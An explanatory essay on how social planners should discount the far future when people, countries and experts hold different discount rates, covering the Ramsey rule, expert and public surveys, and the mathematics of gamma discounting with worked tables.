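# Different discount rates across groups and the case for a low long-run social discount rate

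## What does it mean to discount the future, and whose rate is in question?

Discounting means giving a future cost or benefit less weight than an equal one today. Governments discount whenever they compare projects whose costs and benefits fall in different years, such as a flood barrier, a store for nuclear waste or a cut in carbon emissions. The social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a government or planner lowers that weight. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD treats it as the rate at which the price of a unit of consumption falls the later that consumption occurs.

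Individuals differ in how long they will wait for a reward, countries set different official discount rates, and economists who specialise in the subject recommend different ones. If the groups in a society differ in this way, a planner has to decide which rate to use for the distant future. Over long horizons, the combined rate usually moves towards the rate of the most patient group rather than staying at a simple average. Whether policy should follow that result depends on what the rates measure, and "discount rate" has several meanings.

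### The discount factor

The discount factor is the weight a planner gives today to one unit of benefit at a future date. At a constant rate r, compounded continuously, the factor for a benefit t years away is exp(-rt). At a rate of 1%, the factor for a benefit 100 years away is exp(-1), or about 0.37, so a planner would pay up to about $368,000 today to secure $1 million in a century. At 5%, the factor is exp(-5), or about 0.0067, and the planner would pay at most about $6,700. The ratio between the two amounts is close to 1 for benefits a few years away and grows exponentially with t.

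| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.0067 | 55 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.000045 | about 3,000 |

Moderate discount rates also greatly reduce the present value of the far future. Heal points out in *Discounting* that, at 3%, $100 a century from now is worth only about $5 today.

The discount rate is the proportional speed at which the discount factor falls. It need not be constant. A rate that starts at 5% and later drops gives distant benefits far more weight than a constant 5% rate.

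### Discounting goods and discounting welfare

A "unit of benefit" can be a unit of goods or of welfare. Broome (1994), in *Discounting the Future*, traces much of the quarrel between economists and philosophers to this ambiguity. Economists typically discount commodities, the things people buy and sell, while philosophers who object to discounting typically have people's well-being in mind. Broome argues that someone can consistently discount commodities and refuse to discount well-being.

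Discounting can apply to welfare or to consumption, and each has its own rate. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less just because it comes later. The consumption discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which extra goods or money count for less. The two differ because an extra $100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If people in the future are richer than people today, extra goods will do less for them, even when a planner counts their welfare in full.

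How much less an extra dollar is worth to someone who consumes more depends on the elasticity of marginal utility, η. If u(c) is the welfare a person gets from consumption c, u′(c) is the extra welfare from a little more consumption, and u″(c) is the rate at which that extra welfare changes as consumption rises, then η = -c·u″(c)/u′(c). When a person's consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar to them falls by about η%.

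*Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) offers a thought experiment for choosing η. A planner takes $1 from someone who consumes twice as much as the recipient, and part of it is lost in transit. The largest loss that still leaves the transfer worthwhile is a fraction 1 - 2^(-η) of the dollar. A planner who would tolerate losing at most a quarter of the dollar has an η of about 0.4, while a limit of half implies η = 1 and three quarters implies η = 2. Values in common use run from 1 to 4, and at 4 the planner would accept losing up to 94 cents. In the standard model, η also measures aversion to risk and the desire for smooth consumption over time. Analysts usually hold η constant at all levels of consumption, which Millner and Heal regard as an essentially arbitrary choice ethically, made for analytic simplicity.

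The Ramsey rule joins these quantities. It takes its name from Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who studied optimal saving in 1928:

r = ρ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per head. The rule follows in a few steps:

1. One more unit of goods in year t adds welfare u′(c_t), which the planner multiplies by exp(-ρt) because it comes later.
2. Relative to a unit of goods today, its value is therefore exp(-ρt)·u′(c_t)/u′(c_0).
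3. With a constant η, u′(c) is proportional to c^(-η). If consumption grows at the rate g, the ratio u′(c_t)/u′(c_0) equals exp(-ηgt).
4. The product is exp(-(ρ + ηg)t), a discount factor that falls at the rate ρ + ηg.

Suppose a planner sets ρ = 0, so that a person's welfare counts the same in every century, and takes η = 2 and g = 2%. Then r = 0 + 2 × 2% = 4%. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* lists these values for an official French report of 2005. After 100 years of 2% growth, consumption per head is about 7.4 times today's level. With η = 2, an extra unit of goods is then worth 1/7.4², or about 0.018, of what it is worth now. So this planner, who has no bias against later people, would turn down a project that costs $1 million today and delivers $50 million in a century.

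Heal notes that the consumption discount rate, r, may be negative if consumption falls over time. With ρ = 0, η = 2 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, r is -2%, and extra goods count for more the later they arrive. An argument for a low ρ is therefore not enough to establish a low r, which also depends on η and the growth rate of consumption.

Two planners can also reach nearly the same r from different premises. According to Millner and Heal, the British government's manual for project appraisal, the Green Book, combined ρ = 1.5%, η = 1 and g = 2% to get 3.5% for horizons under 30 years. The French economist Christian Gollier prefers ρ = 0, η = 2 and g = 2%, subtracts a little because future growth is risky, and arrives at 3.6%. If consumption per head stopped rising, however, the British figures would give 1.5% and Gollier's would give zero or slightly less. When Drupp, Freeman and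 colleagues (2015) surveyed experts on discounting, only a minority of the replies conformed to the simple form of the rule.

Market interest rates correspond to r, the consumption discount rate. Millner and Heal explain that in a perfect market, people borrow or lend until their consumption discount rate equals the interest rate. Impatient people bring consumption forward and patient people postpone it, until both discount a little extra consumption next year at the same rate. Their values of ρ still differ, so we cannot infer how patient anyone is from an interest rate alone.

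A planner may also get different discount rates from an interest rate and the Ramsey rule, and Greaves explains why this need not be a contradiction. Suppose the rule gives 3%, a public project returns 4%, and other available investments return 5%. The project is better than consuming the money now, because 4% exceeds 3%, but the other investments are better still.

### The planner and the welfare weights

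Economists usually frame the choice of a social rate as the problem of a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who allocates resources so as to make a weighted sum of people's welfare as large as possible. For groups that differ in their pure rates, the sum is

W = Σ w_i ∫ exp(-ρ_i t)·u(c_i(t)) dt

where c_i(t) is the consumption of group i at date t and ρ_i is that group's own pure rate. The integral adds up the group's welfare over time. The number w_i is its welfare weight, by which the planner multiplies the total. A group with a larger weight gets more, other things equal. Much of the literature on discounting leaves this step out: Greaves observes that the standard framework proceeds as though everyone alive at a given date consumed the same amount, which she calls far from innocuous.

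A plan is Pareto efficient if no change to it could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. This is a weak test, because very unequal plans can pass it. If two hungry people share ten loaves, every division that uses up the bread is efficient, including ten for one and none for the other. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, use the standard result that for every efficient plan there is a set of welfare weights under which it maximizes the planner's sum. Efficiency therefore rules out waste but does not determine the weights. Choosing them requires a judgement about who should have how much.

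If everyone had the same ρ, the planner could treat society as a single representative agent, an imagined person whose preferences reproduce the choices or welfare of the whole group. Pakhnin (2021) notes in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* that once two people have different rates, it is no longer clear who should represent them.

### Describing a spread of rates

For two groups one can simply write down both rates. For a whole population, or a few thousand economists, a compact description of the spread is more useful, and the usual one in this field is the gamma distribution. It is a skewed distribution over positive numbers with two parameters, a shape α and a rate β. The density at a value x is

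f(x) = β^α · x^(α-1) · exp(-βx) / Γ(α), for x > 0

where Γ(α), the gamma function, is the constant that makes the total probability equal to one. The mean is α/β and the variance is α/β².

The parameter α controls the shape of the curve. When α is below 1, the density is highest next to zero and falls steadily as the rate rises. At α = 1 it is the exponential distribution, which also falls steadily but starts from a finite height. When α is above 1, the curve peaks at (α - 1)/β and has a longer tail on the right. As α grows, the curve becomes more symmetrical and narrower relative to its mean. The parameter β rescales the horizontal axis, so doubling β halves every rate without changing the shape. The standard deviation divided by the mean is 1/√α, so the relative spread depends only on α.

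All three distributions below have a mean rate of 4% a year. (With rates in decimals, so that 4% is 0.04, β is a number of years.)

| α | β | Standard deviation | Peak of the curve | Share of rates below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4% | at zero | 22% |
| 4 | 100 | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| 16 | 400 | 1% | 3.75% | under 0.001% |

The last column matters most over long horizons, because only people with very low rates still give a distant benefit noticeable weight. The gamma form suits a population in which most rates are in the low single figures and a few are much higher. It excludes negative rates, although r can be negative when consumption is falling, and it can only approximate a group of people who all answer exactly zero.

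### Three ways in which people can differ

Suppose Anna tells an interviewer that her discount rate is 2%, and Ben says his is 6%. Their answers could differ for at least three reasons.

Ben may be more impatient about his own consumption. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use "time preference" only for the preference for utility now over utility later, and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including doubt that it will arrive and the prospect that one's tastes will change. Estimates of personal rates often mix the two, and they vary enormously. Gollier and Zeckhauser cite a study in which individual rates ranged from 0 to 70% a year. At 70%, a benefit 30 years away has less than a billionth of the weight of the same benefit today. A person may well discount a bonus payment at that rate without wanting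 the state to apply it to nuclear waste.

Anna and Ben may instead hold different ethical views about how society should treat later generations. Someone who runs up credit-card debt can still believe that a government should give full weight to the welfare of people in the next century. Pakhnin suggests that people tend to be more patient about public goods or social values than about their own spending. The best-known disagreement of this kind is between Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's review of the economics of climate change, and the American economist William Nordhaus. Stern set ρ at 0.1% and Nordhaus at 1.5%. Pakhnin calculates that welfare 100 years from now has a weight of about 0.9 for Stern and 0.23 for Nordhaus.

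Nordhaus derived his discount rate from market returns, on the principle that policy should respect the choices people actually make. Millner and Heal object that these choices are a poor guide for long horizons, because the people a decision will affect most in 100 years are not yet born and take no part in today's markets. They also object that how people behave does not establish how a society should behave.

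Anna and Ben may also agree on all of this and disagree only in their forecasts, one of which will prove more accurate. Both may think that a government should discount at whatever interest rate prevails, with Anna expecting decades of slow growth and low returns and Ben expecting a boom.

These differences call for different treatment. When people differ in impatience about their own consumption, a planner can give Ben more early and Anna more later, and both may gain. The planner can't do this when they hold rival ethical views about the climate, because everyone must share one climate policy. When people disagree about forecasts, the planner can pool the forecasts as evidence, and each additional independent forecaster narrows the range of plausible future rates. Polling more people on an ethical question only measures their disagreement more precisely.

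The economist Martin Weitzman, who introduced gamma discounting, asked economists for a single discount rate each, so a reply could be a moral judgement, a forecast or some of both. *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) shows that the combined rate can fall quickly as the horizon lengthens if the replies are irreducible ethical judgements, but falls much more slowly if they are forecasts. The ethical reading triples the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage done by one more tonne of emissions.

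## How widely do discount rates differ between people, countries and experts?

When asked what discount rate a government should use, most economists name a figure between 0 and 6% a year. When members of the public choose between money now and money later, their choices often imply personal rates several times higher. The two groups are answering different questions, so the wording of each survey matters.

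### What economists recommend

In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) used replies from 2,160 economists he had emailed, not all of them specialists in discounting. He asked what real (after-inflation) interest rate they would use, all things considered, to discount the expected costs and benefits of projects to limit climate change. According to Freeman and Groom, the accompanying text invited a "gut feeling" or an answer "off the top of your head". *The Rate of Discount for Public Investments*, a chapter of the textbook *Public Finance*, reports that many economists were reluctant to name a single rate and that Weitzman pressed them for one.

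The replies came from 48 countries and ranged from -3% to 27%. Most were between 1% and 6%, and only three were negative. The most common reply was 2%, the median was 3% and the mean was 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94%. A long tail of high rates pulls the mean above the median, as in a gamma distribution. Weitzman did not ask respondents to explain their answers.

In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked economists about the components of the social discount rate separately. They identified 627 economists who had published on social discounting in leading journals since 2000. In 2014, 185 of them supplied numbers and another 12 sent only comments. Respondents imagined advising an international organisation on public projects with consequences for later generations. For each item below, they gave a single world figure for horizons of more than 100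 years. The social discount rate applied to certainty equivalents, meaning guaranteed amounts worth as much as the risky benefits they replace, so respondents did not have to allow for the risk of any particular project.

| Item | Mean | Median | Commonest reply | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure rate of time preference, ρ | 1.10% | 0.50% | 0% | 0 to 8% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, η | 1.35 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
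| Growth of consumption per head, g | 1.70% | 1.60% | 2% | -2 to 5% |
| Real risk-free interest rate | 2.38% | 2% | 2% | 0 to 6% |
| Recommended social discount rate | 2.27% | 2% | 2% | 0 to 10% |

Of the five quantities, ρ, the rate of pure time preference, varies most relative to its mean. About 38% of respondents put it between 0 and 0.1%, close to Stern's value, while others went as high as 8%. These replies do not show the broad consensus for a zero or near-zero ρ that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 2014.

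The experts agreed more closely on the social discount rate itself. Each also gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. A rate of 2% fell within that range for 77% of the experts, and 92% had a range that included at least some rates between 1% and 3%. Stern's central rate of 1.4% was acceptable to 58% of the experts, and the 4.5% rate that Nordhaus used was acceptable to 31%.

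The experts agree much more on the rate than on the reasoning behind it. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own ρ, η and g into the Ramsey rule, the resulting rates averaged 3.48%, more than a percentage point above what the same experts recommended. Some had lowered their recommendation because growth is uncertain or because natural goods will become scarcer. Respondents also divided 100 points between two grounds for the rate, justice towards future generations and forecast market returns. The fitted relationship implies that someone who put every point on market returns would recommend a rate about 2 percentage points higher than someone who put every point on justice.

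Only 14 of the respondents worked outside Europe and the Americas. The overall mean may also be slightly too low, because Europeans were more likely to reply and recommended lower rates, averaging 1.91% compared with 2.60% for everyone else. The researchers followed up with a random group of people who had not answered, and the 13 who then gave a social discount rate averaged 2.02%, which suggests that non-respondents did not hold very different views.

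Economists have no special authority on the ethical part of the question, so Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, gave the same survey to philosophers who had written on discounting. Twenty-nine replied, but only 15 gave any numbers. Of those who gave a figure for ρ, 64% chose exactly zero, compared with 25% of the economists. But their mean social rate was 2.27%, the same as the economists', and all but one of those who gave a range could accept 2%. Some questions drew as few as ten answers, so these percentages are based on very few people. Nearly all the philosophers wrote comments, and many rejected the utilitarian framework that the questions were based on.

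In *The Discounting Premium Puzzle*, Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2022) focused on project risk, which Drupp and colleagues had deliberately left out. Early in 2021 they wrote to 5,392 economists from the top tenth of a ranking by research output, whatever their field. Of the 948 who answered the opening question, about three quarters said a government should adjust its discount rate to the risk of the project.

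The usual argument for adjusting the discount rate compares projects that are most useful in good times with projects that are most useful in bad times. A new railway line is most useful in a boom, when people are already well off. Extra intensive-care beds are most useful in a pandemic, when the economy shrinks and an additional dollar of benefit matters more. If both have the same expected benefits, the beds also provide insurance, and a lower discount rate accounts for that extra value.

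The economists who favoured adjusting discount rates for risk made only small adjustments. For benefits ten years away, their mean rates were 3.38% for railways, 2.79% for health care and 2.28% for climate projects, compared with 2.30% for a benefit that is certain. Their rate for railways was therefore 0.6 percentage points above their rate for health care. Gollier and colleagues calculate that the gap would be about 4.6 points even with a modest risk premium of 2 points for a project as risky as the whole economy. Economists who preferred a single rate for all projects recommended 2.53% on average at ten years and 2.26% at 100 years, though 42% of them gave the same figure for both.

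This survey is broader than the one by Drupp and colleagues, but its respondents are less expert. On average, they rated their familiarity with social discounting at 3.9 out of 10. The response rate was 17.6%. Most of the project rates concern a ten-year horizon, so they are weak evidence about the distant future.

Governments also use different rates. Gollier and colleagues reported that in 2022 the Netherlands used 2.25% for most public projects, while American agencies commonly used 7% and sometimes 3%. France used 1.2% for a riskless project and added 2 percentage points for one with average exposure to the economy. A benefit 100 years away gets about 100 times as much weight at 2.25% as at 7%.

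### Patience among the public

The broadest data on ordinary people come from the Global Preference Survey, designed by Armin Falk and colleagues. It covers about 80,000 people in 76 countries, with a representative sample in each. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025) describe how it measures patience in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*. Respondents first say how willing they are to give up something beneficial today to benefit more later. They then make five hypothetical choices between a payment now and a larger one in a year. Each answer determines the next offer, which narrows down the smallest later payment the person would wait for. The designers had checked these questions against an experiment with real payments.

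Falk and colleagues combine both parts of their patience measure in an index that runs from about -1.3 to 2.8. They found substantial differences in patience between countries and larger ones within them. The index has no unit, so it can show that one person is more patient than another, but it doesn't give either person's yearly discount rate.

Dong and colleagues convert the index into rates by rescaling it so that its 5th and 95th percentiles match those in the survey by Drupp and colleagues. This gives the public a mean consumption discount rate of about 7%, well above the 4% from Weitzman's survey of economists. But the scale comes from economists' replies to the Drupp survey, so the 7% is not an independent measurement of the public's rate. The Global Preference Survey itself provides the ranking of respondents and the pattern of differences between them.

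In the simplest experiments that estimate yearly discount rates, a researcher offers a participant $100 today or a larger sum later, and raises the later sum until the participant chooses to wait. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, collected 927 estimates from 56 studies published over four decades. The estimates had a mean of 80% a year and a median of 37%, and ranged from -40% to 1,370%.

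Matousek and colleagues argue that selective reporting inflates the mean discount rate. Noisy experiments sometimes produce negative rates and sometimes enormous ones. Researchers tend to discard the negative results as implausible but publish the large ones, because there is no clear upper limit on plausible rates. In the data, the least precise estimates are the highest, as this would predict. Correcting for selective reporting lowers the mean to between 15 and 33%, depending on the method, and they prefer 33%. They acknowledge that part of the pattern may have another explanation, since many experiments only offer more money for waiting, so participants cannot reveal a negative rate.

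These experiments usually involve small sums, but John Warner and Saul Pleeter studied a much bigger decision in *The Personal Discount Rate* (2001). When the United States reduced its armed forces in the early 1990s, it offered more than 65,000 departing members either a lump sum or an annuity, a fixed yearly payment over many years. The annuity was worth more to anyone who discounted at less than about 17% a year, but more than half of the officers and more than nine in ten of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum. Warner and Pleeter estimated personal rates from 0 to over 30%, which varied with age, education and the size of the payment. High private rates therefore also appear when people make real choices about large sums.

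### From private choices to views on later centuries

At the corrected experimental mean annual discount rate of 33%, a government would pay at most about 41 cents today for a benefit of $1 trillion a century from now. Hardly anyone who chooses a lump sum over an annuity would endorse using that rate for public policy.

Estimated rates differ partly because private choices reflect more than time preference. A soldier with high-interest debts gains from cash now even if they care about next year's welfare as much as this year's. In many experiments, researchers also assume that a second $100 is worth as much to the participant as the first, which distorts the estimates when it is false. People even apply different rates to different things, so there is no single personal rate for a government to adopt. In the studies that Matousek and colleagues reviewed, participants were less patient about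 health than about money.

The choices are also a poor guide to climate policy because the person who waits a year for a larger payment is the one who receives it. With climate policy, people alive now bear much of the cost, and many of those who benefit are not yet born.

Private choices show that people differ widely in how they trade present for future money, and they help predict who will save, borrow or accept a lump sum. They might also indicate who is likely to favour long-term public spending, if private and social patience go together. Dong and colleagues assume that they do because it "stands to reason", and note how little anyone knows about the size of the difference. To test the assumption, a researcher would have to ask the same people about both private and social choices.

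### How well does a gamma distribution fit?

A gamma distribution can match any positive mean and standard deviation. Its shape α is the mean squared divided by the variance, and its rate β is the mean divided by the variance. Applying these formulas to the expert surveys gives the following values, with β calculated from discount rates expressed as decimals.

| Replies | Mean | Standard deviation | α | β |
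|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzman, rate for climate projects | 3.96% | 2.94% | 1.8 | 46 |
| Drupp and colleagues, social discount rate | 2.27% | 1.62% | 2.0 | 86 |
| Gollier and colleagues, rate for climate projects | 2.28% | 2.22% | 1.1 | 46 |
| Drupp and colleagues, ρ | 1.10% | 1.47% | 0.56 | 51 |

Since Weitzman's survey, the standard deviation of economists' rates for climate projects has fallen from 2.94 to 2.22%, but the mean has fallen proportionally more. The spread has therefore grown relative to the mean, and α, which depends only on this relative spread, has dropped from 1.8 to 1.1. Gollier and colleagues suggest that the lower standard deviation shows convergence, but these figures are not good evidence of it. They also don't prove that opinion has become more divided, because the samples and questions differ too much.

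The gamma curve approximates Weitzman's replies reasonably well. Dong and colleagues find that using it in place of the actual replies changes an estimate of the social cost of carbon by only about 5%. The lower tail is less certain. Freeman and Groom dropped the zero and negative replies and chose the parameters that make the remaining ones most probable, which gave α = 2.54 and β = 63.08. Their distribution still has a mean of about 4%, but only 6% of it lies below a rate of 1%, compared with 11% of the distribution in the table.

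The curve fits less well for ρ. The gamma distribution in the last row has a median of 0.55%, close to the experts' 0.5%, but it places only 21% of rates at or below 0.1%, compared with 38% of the replies. It also assigns no probability to a rate of exactly zero, which was the answer of a quarter of the economists and most of the philosophers who gave a figure.

The omission makes little difference over a few decades but matters in the very long run. Suppose a planner averages the weights that these economists would give to welfare at some future date. The average stays above 0.25 however distant the date, because the quarter of economists with a ρ of zero give every date full weight. Under the fitted gamma distribution, the average drops below 0.25 after about 550 years and continues towards zero.

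One remedy is to combine a gamma distribution for the positive rates with a separate group at zero. Dong and colleagues try this for the public, 5% of whom have a rate of zero on the study's scale. They multiply the gamma rate, α/(β + t), by the share of people whose rates are positive. If the planner is averaging discount factors, this formula gives the correct rate at the start but too high a rate later. As the horizon lengthens, people with positive rates give the future less weight, so those at zero account for a growing part of the average and lower the combined rate more than the formula does.

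## Why does a mixture of constant rates act like a falling rate?

In gamma discounting, the planner averages people's discount factors for each future date and then works out which rate would produce that average. An example with two people shows why that rate is lower for later dates. Suppose one discounts at 1% a year and the other at 7%, neither ever changes their rate, and the planner gives them equal weight.

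### Two people at 1% and 7%

At 100 years, the patient person's factor is exp(-1), or 0.368, and the impatient person's is exp(-7), or 0.0009. The average is 0.184. The average rate to horizon H, R(H), is the constant rate that gives the same average factor at that horizon, so R(100) = -ln(0.184)/100, or 1.69%.

| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | R(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
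| 1 | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 4.0% |
| 30 | 0.741 | 0.122 | 0.432 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.0009 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 400 | 0.018 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.009 | 1.2% |

After one year the two factors are nearly equal, so both people's rates affect the average. After 100 years the 7% factor is so small that the 1% factor makes up 99.8% of the total. Weitzman (2009), in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, wrote that the higher rates "discount themselves exponentially out of existence". From that point the average shrinks at barely more than 1% a year.

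Economists often explain the same result with Jensen's inequality, a general fact about averages of curved functions. The discount factor exp(-rt) falls steeply at low rates and slowly at high ones. At 100 years, cutting a rate from 4% to 1% raises the factor by 0.35, while raising it from 4% to 7% lowers the factor by only 0.017. The average factor is therefore always above the factor at the average rate, and the gap widens as the rates spread out. Freeman and Groom compare the 1% and 7% pair with a pair at 3% and 5%, which has the same mean. For the closer pair, R(H) is still 3.6% at 100 years and 3.2% at 400.

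R(H) approaches 1% slowly. At long horizons the impatient person adds almost nothing to the sum but still counts as one of the two people in the average, so the combined factor is about half of exp(-0.01H). Halving the factor adds about 0.69/H to the rate, so R(400) is 1.17% rather than 1%.

The planner's weights affect how long the fall takes but not where it ends. If one person in 100 discounts at 1% and the other 99 at 7%, the patient person accounts for half of the average discount factor after about 77 years. R(H) is still about 6.1% at that point because it averages over the earlier decades, when the rate was higher. It drops to about 2.2% by year 400.

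### Weitzman's limit

The general result comes from Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. His weights were the probabilities of different scenarios for the return on capital, but the algebra is the same when they are shares of a population. Let p_i be the weight on rate r_i. The forward rate r(t), the rate at which the combined discount factor is falling at date t, is then a weighted average of the individual rates:

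r(t) = Σ s_i(t)·r_i, where s_i(t) = p_i·exp(-r_i t) / Σ_j p_j·exp(-r_j t)

Here s_i(t) is the share of the combined factor that comes from rate r_i. Call the lowest rate r_1. For any higher rate, the ratio of the two shares is

s_i(t)/s_1(t) = (p_i/p_1)·exp(-(r_i - r_1)t)

which shrinks to zero as t grows. The share of the lowest rate therefore tends to one, and the forward rate tends to r_1. R(H) has the same limit, since it is the average of the forward rates from today to H. Weitzman proves the limit for individual rates that vary over time as well, provided that each settles down to some value that isn't negative.

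He also finds how fast the forward rate falls. When the individual rates are constant,

dr/dt = -Σ s_i(t)·(r_i - r(t))²

The right-hand side is minus the variance of the rates, weighted by their current shares. For the pair at 1% and 7%, the variance starts at 0.03², or 0.0009, so the forward rate initially drops by 0.09 percentage points a year. For the pair at 3% and 5%, it initially drops by only 0.01 points a year. The fall slows as the higher rates lose share, and stops when only one rate remains.

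Even if the discount rate later falls, the years before the fall are still discounted at the earlier, higher rate. Weitzman imagines a known rate up to some date and an uncertain one afterwards. Suppose the rate is 4% for 50 years and then permanently either 1% or 7%, with equal probability. A dollar due in 150 years is worth about 2.5 cents today, compared with 11 cents if the same uncertain rate applied from the start.

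For the combined rate to fall, the differences between rates also have to last. If a coin toss set the rate at 1% or 7% afresh every year, each year would multiply the expected discount factor by 0.961, and the combined rate would stay at 3.96%. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014), in *Declining Discount Rates*, make this point about uncertain interest rates, where persistence is an empirical question. People who each hold to a constant rate meet this condition automatically.

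The limit is also of little use if individuals themselves discount at falling rates, because the result that the most patient person comes to dominate the average depends on exponential discounting. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) studies people whose discount factors are hyperbolic, of the form 1/(1 + ht), where a larger h means more impatience. Each person's yearly rate then tends to zero, so there is no single lowest rate for the mixture to approach. Everyone also continues to affect the average, since no one's factor vanishes relative to the others. For example, someone with h = 0.03 always gives the future at least a third of the weight given by someone with h = 0.01. In the far future, the mixture behaves like a hyperbolic discounter whose h is the harmonic mean of the individual values. For three people at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, that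 is about 0.0164, below the ordinary mean of 0.02 but well above the lowest value.

### From two people to a gamma distribution

With a continuous spread of rates, an integral replaces the sum. For the gamma density f(r), the average discount factor at date t is

D(t) = ∫ exp(-rt)·f(r) dr

where the integral runs over all positive rates. The solution takes a few steps:

1. Insert the gamma density and combine the two exponentials: D(t) = (β^α/Γ(α)) ∫ r^(α-1)·exp(-(β+t)r) dr.
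2. For any positive a and b, the integral of x^(a-1)·exp(-bx) over positive x is Γ(a)/b^a. With a = α and b = β + t, the integral in step 1 equals Γ(α)/(β+t)^α.
3. Cancel Γ(α), which leaves D(t) = (β/(β+t))^α.
4. The forward rate is -D′(t)/D(t), which equals α/(β+t).
5. The average rate to horizon H is R(H) = -ln(D(H))/H, which equals (α/H)·ln(1 + H/β).

Apart from a constant, the expression inside the integral in Step 1 is another gamma density, with the same shape α but with β + t in place of β. This density is the weighted distribution of rates at time t, and it concentrates near zero as t grows. Its mean, α/(β+t), is the forward rate, and its variance, α/(β+t)², is the speed at which the forward rate falls. At t = β the forward rate is half its starting value.

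Freeman and Groom fitted the parameters α = 2.54 and β = 63.08 to the positive replies in Weitzman's survey of economists. With these values, the forward rate starts at 4.03% and falls to half that after 63 years.

| Years ahead | Discount factor | Average rate, R(H) | Forward rate, r(t) | Factor at a constant 4.03% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.37 | 3.29% | 2.73% | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.090 | 2.41% | 1.56% | 0.018 |
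| 400 | 0.0063 | 1.27% | 0.55% | 0.0000001 |

Under gamma discounting, $1 million due in 400 years is worth about $6,300 today. At a constant 4.03%, it is worth about 10 cents. Both methods start from the same mean rate, but gamma discounting gives a value more than 60,000 times as large.

To value a future benefit today, the planner needs the average rate, R(H). The forward rate, r(t), is for comparing neighbouring dates in the future. Someone who applied the forward rate of 0.55% to all 400 years would value the $1 million at about $111,000, nearly 18 times too much. Cropper and colleagues describe an official French schedule in which the forward rate is 4% for 30 years and 2% after that, which gives an average rate of 2.2% to year 300.

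Weitzman's original motive came partly from comparing distant dates. He observed in 1998 that almost nobody feels that a catastrophe four centuries away matters far less than one three centuries away. At a constant rate of 4.03%, the later catastrophe has less than 2% of the weight of the earlier one. Under the fitted gamma distribution, it has about 54%.

The formula adds t to β, so both must be in years and the rates must be in decimals. An appendix by Dong and colleagues fits a gamma distribution to the public's rates with β = 0.29 and reports that the combined rate falls from 7.28% to 0.02% within a century. That β makes sense only for rates in per cent, so the fall to 0.02% appears to come from mixing units. With β = 29 years, their formula gives about 1.6% at year 100.

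### How the left tail sets the limit

The gamma rate falls towards zero because the distribution contains rates arbitrarily close to zero. The fitted curve includes such rates by assumption, whether or not anyone in the survey answered 0.01%. Small changes in how much of the distribution lies near zero have large effects at long horizons. Dong and colleagues fit the same survey with α = 1.78 and β = 45.1, which puts more of the distribution below 1%. The mean hardly changes, at 3.95%, but the present value of $1 million received in 400 years rises from $6,300 to about $17,000.

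A planner might instead assume that no reasonable rate lies below some minimum m, and that the excess over m follows a gamma distribution. The discount factor becomes exp(-mt)·(β/(β+t))^α and the forward rate becomes m + α/(β+t), which tends to m. Suppose m is 1%, and α and β are set so that the mean and standard deviation of the rates, including m, match Freeman and Groom's estimates. The factor at 100 years falls modestly, from 0.090 to 0.072, but the $1 million at 400 years is worth only about $730. Two analysts could agree on the mean and spread of opinion and still get 400-year values that differ by a factor of almost nine, because they made different assumptions about rates that few respondents gave.

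The distribution's tail near zero can even determine whether a total present value is finite. Under gamma discounting, a benefit of $1 a year forever is worth β/(α - 1) dollars, or about $41 with α = 2.54 and β = 63.08. If α is 1 or less, so much of the distribution lies near zero that the sum is infinite. The gamma curve with the mean and standard deviation of experts' views on ρ has an α of 0.56, so it gives infinite value to any constant, endless stream of welfare. In a related result for climate change, *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* shows that expected discounted damage can approach infinity when ρ has even an infinitesimal probability of being close to zero.

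Some people do answer exactly zero. Let δ be their share, and let the remaining rates follow a gamma distribution. Write G(t) for (β/(β+t))^α, the average factor among people with positive rates. The combined factor is

D(t) = δ + (1-δ)·G(t)

The mixture's effective discount rate never falls below δ. If 5% of economists had a rate of zero and the rest followed the fitted curve, $1 million in 400 years would be worth about $56,000 today, and $50,000 of that would come from the 5%.

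To find the forward rate, note that the zero-rate group's factor doesn't change, so D(t) falls only through its second term. That term shrinks by (1-δ)·G(t)·α/(β+t) a year. Dividing by D(t) gives

r(t) = [α/(β+t)] · [(1-δ)·G(t) / (δ + (1-δ)·G(t))]

The second bracket is the share of the combined factor that comes from people with positive rates. It starts at 1-δ and declines to zero. The zero-inflated formula of Dong and colleagues, (1-δ)α/(β+t), keeps this share fixed at 1-δ, so its rate is too high at every date after t = 0.

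Their parameters for the public, δ = 0.05, α = 2.94 and β = 39.3, show the size of the error.

| Years ahead | Forward rate from averaging factors | Forward rate from Dong and colleagues' formula | Average factor | Factor implied by their formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 3.3% | 4.0% | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.67% | 2.0% | 0.073 | 0.029 |
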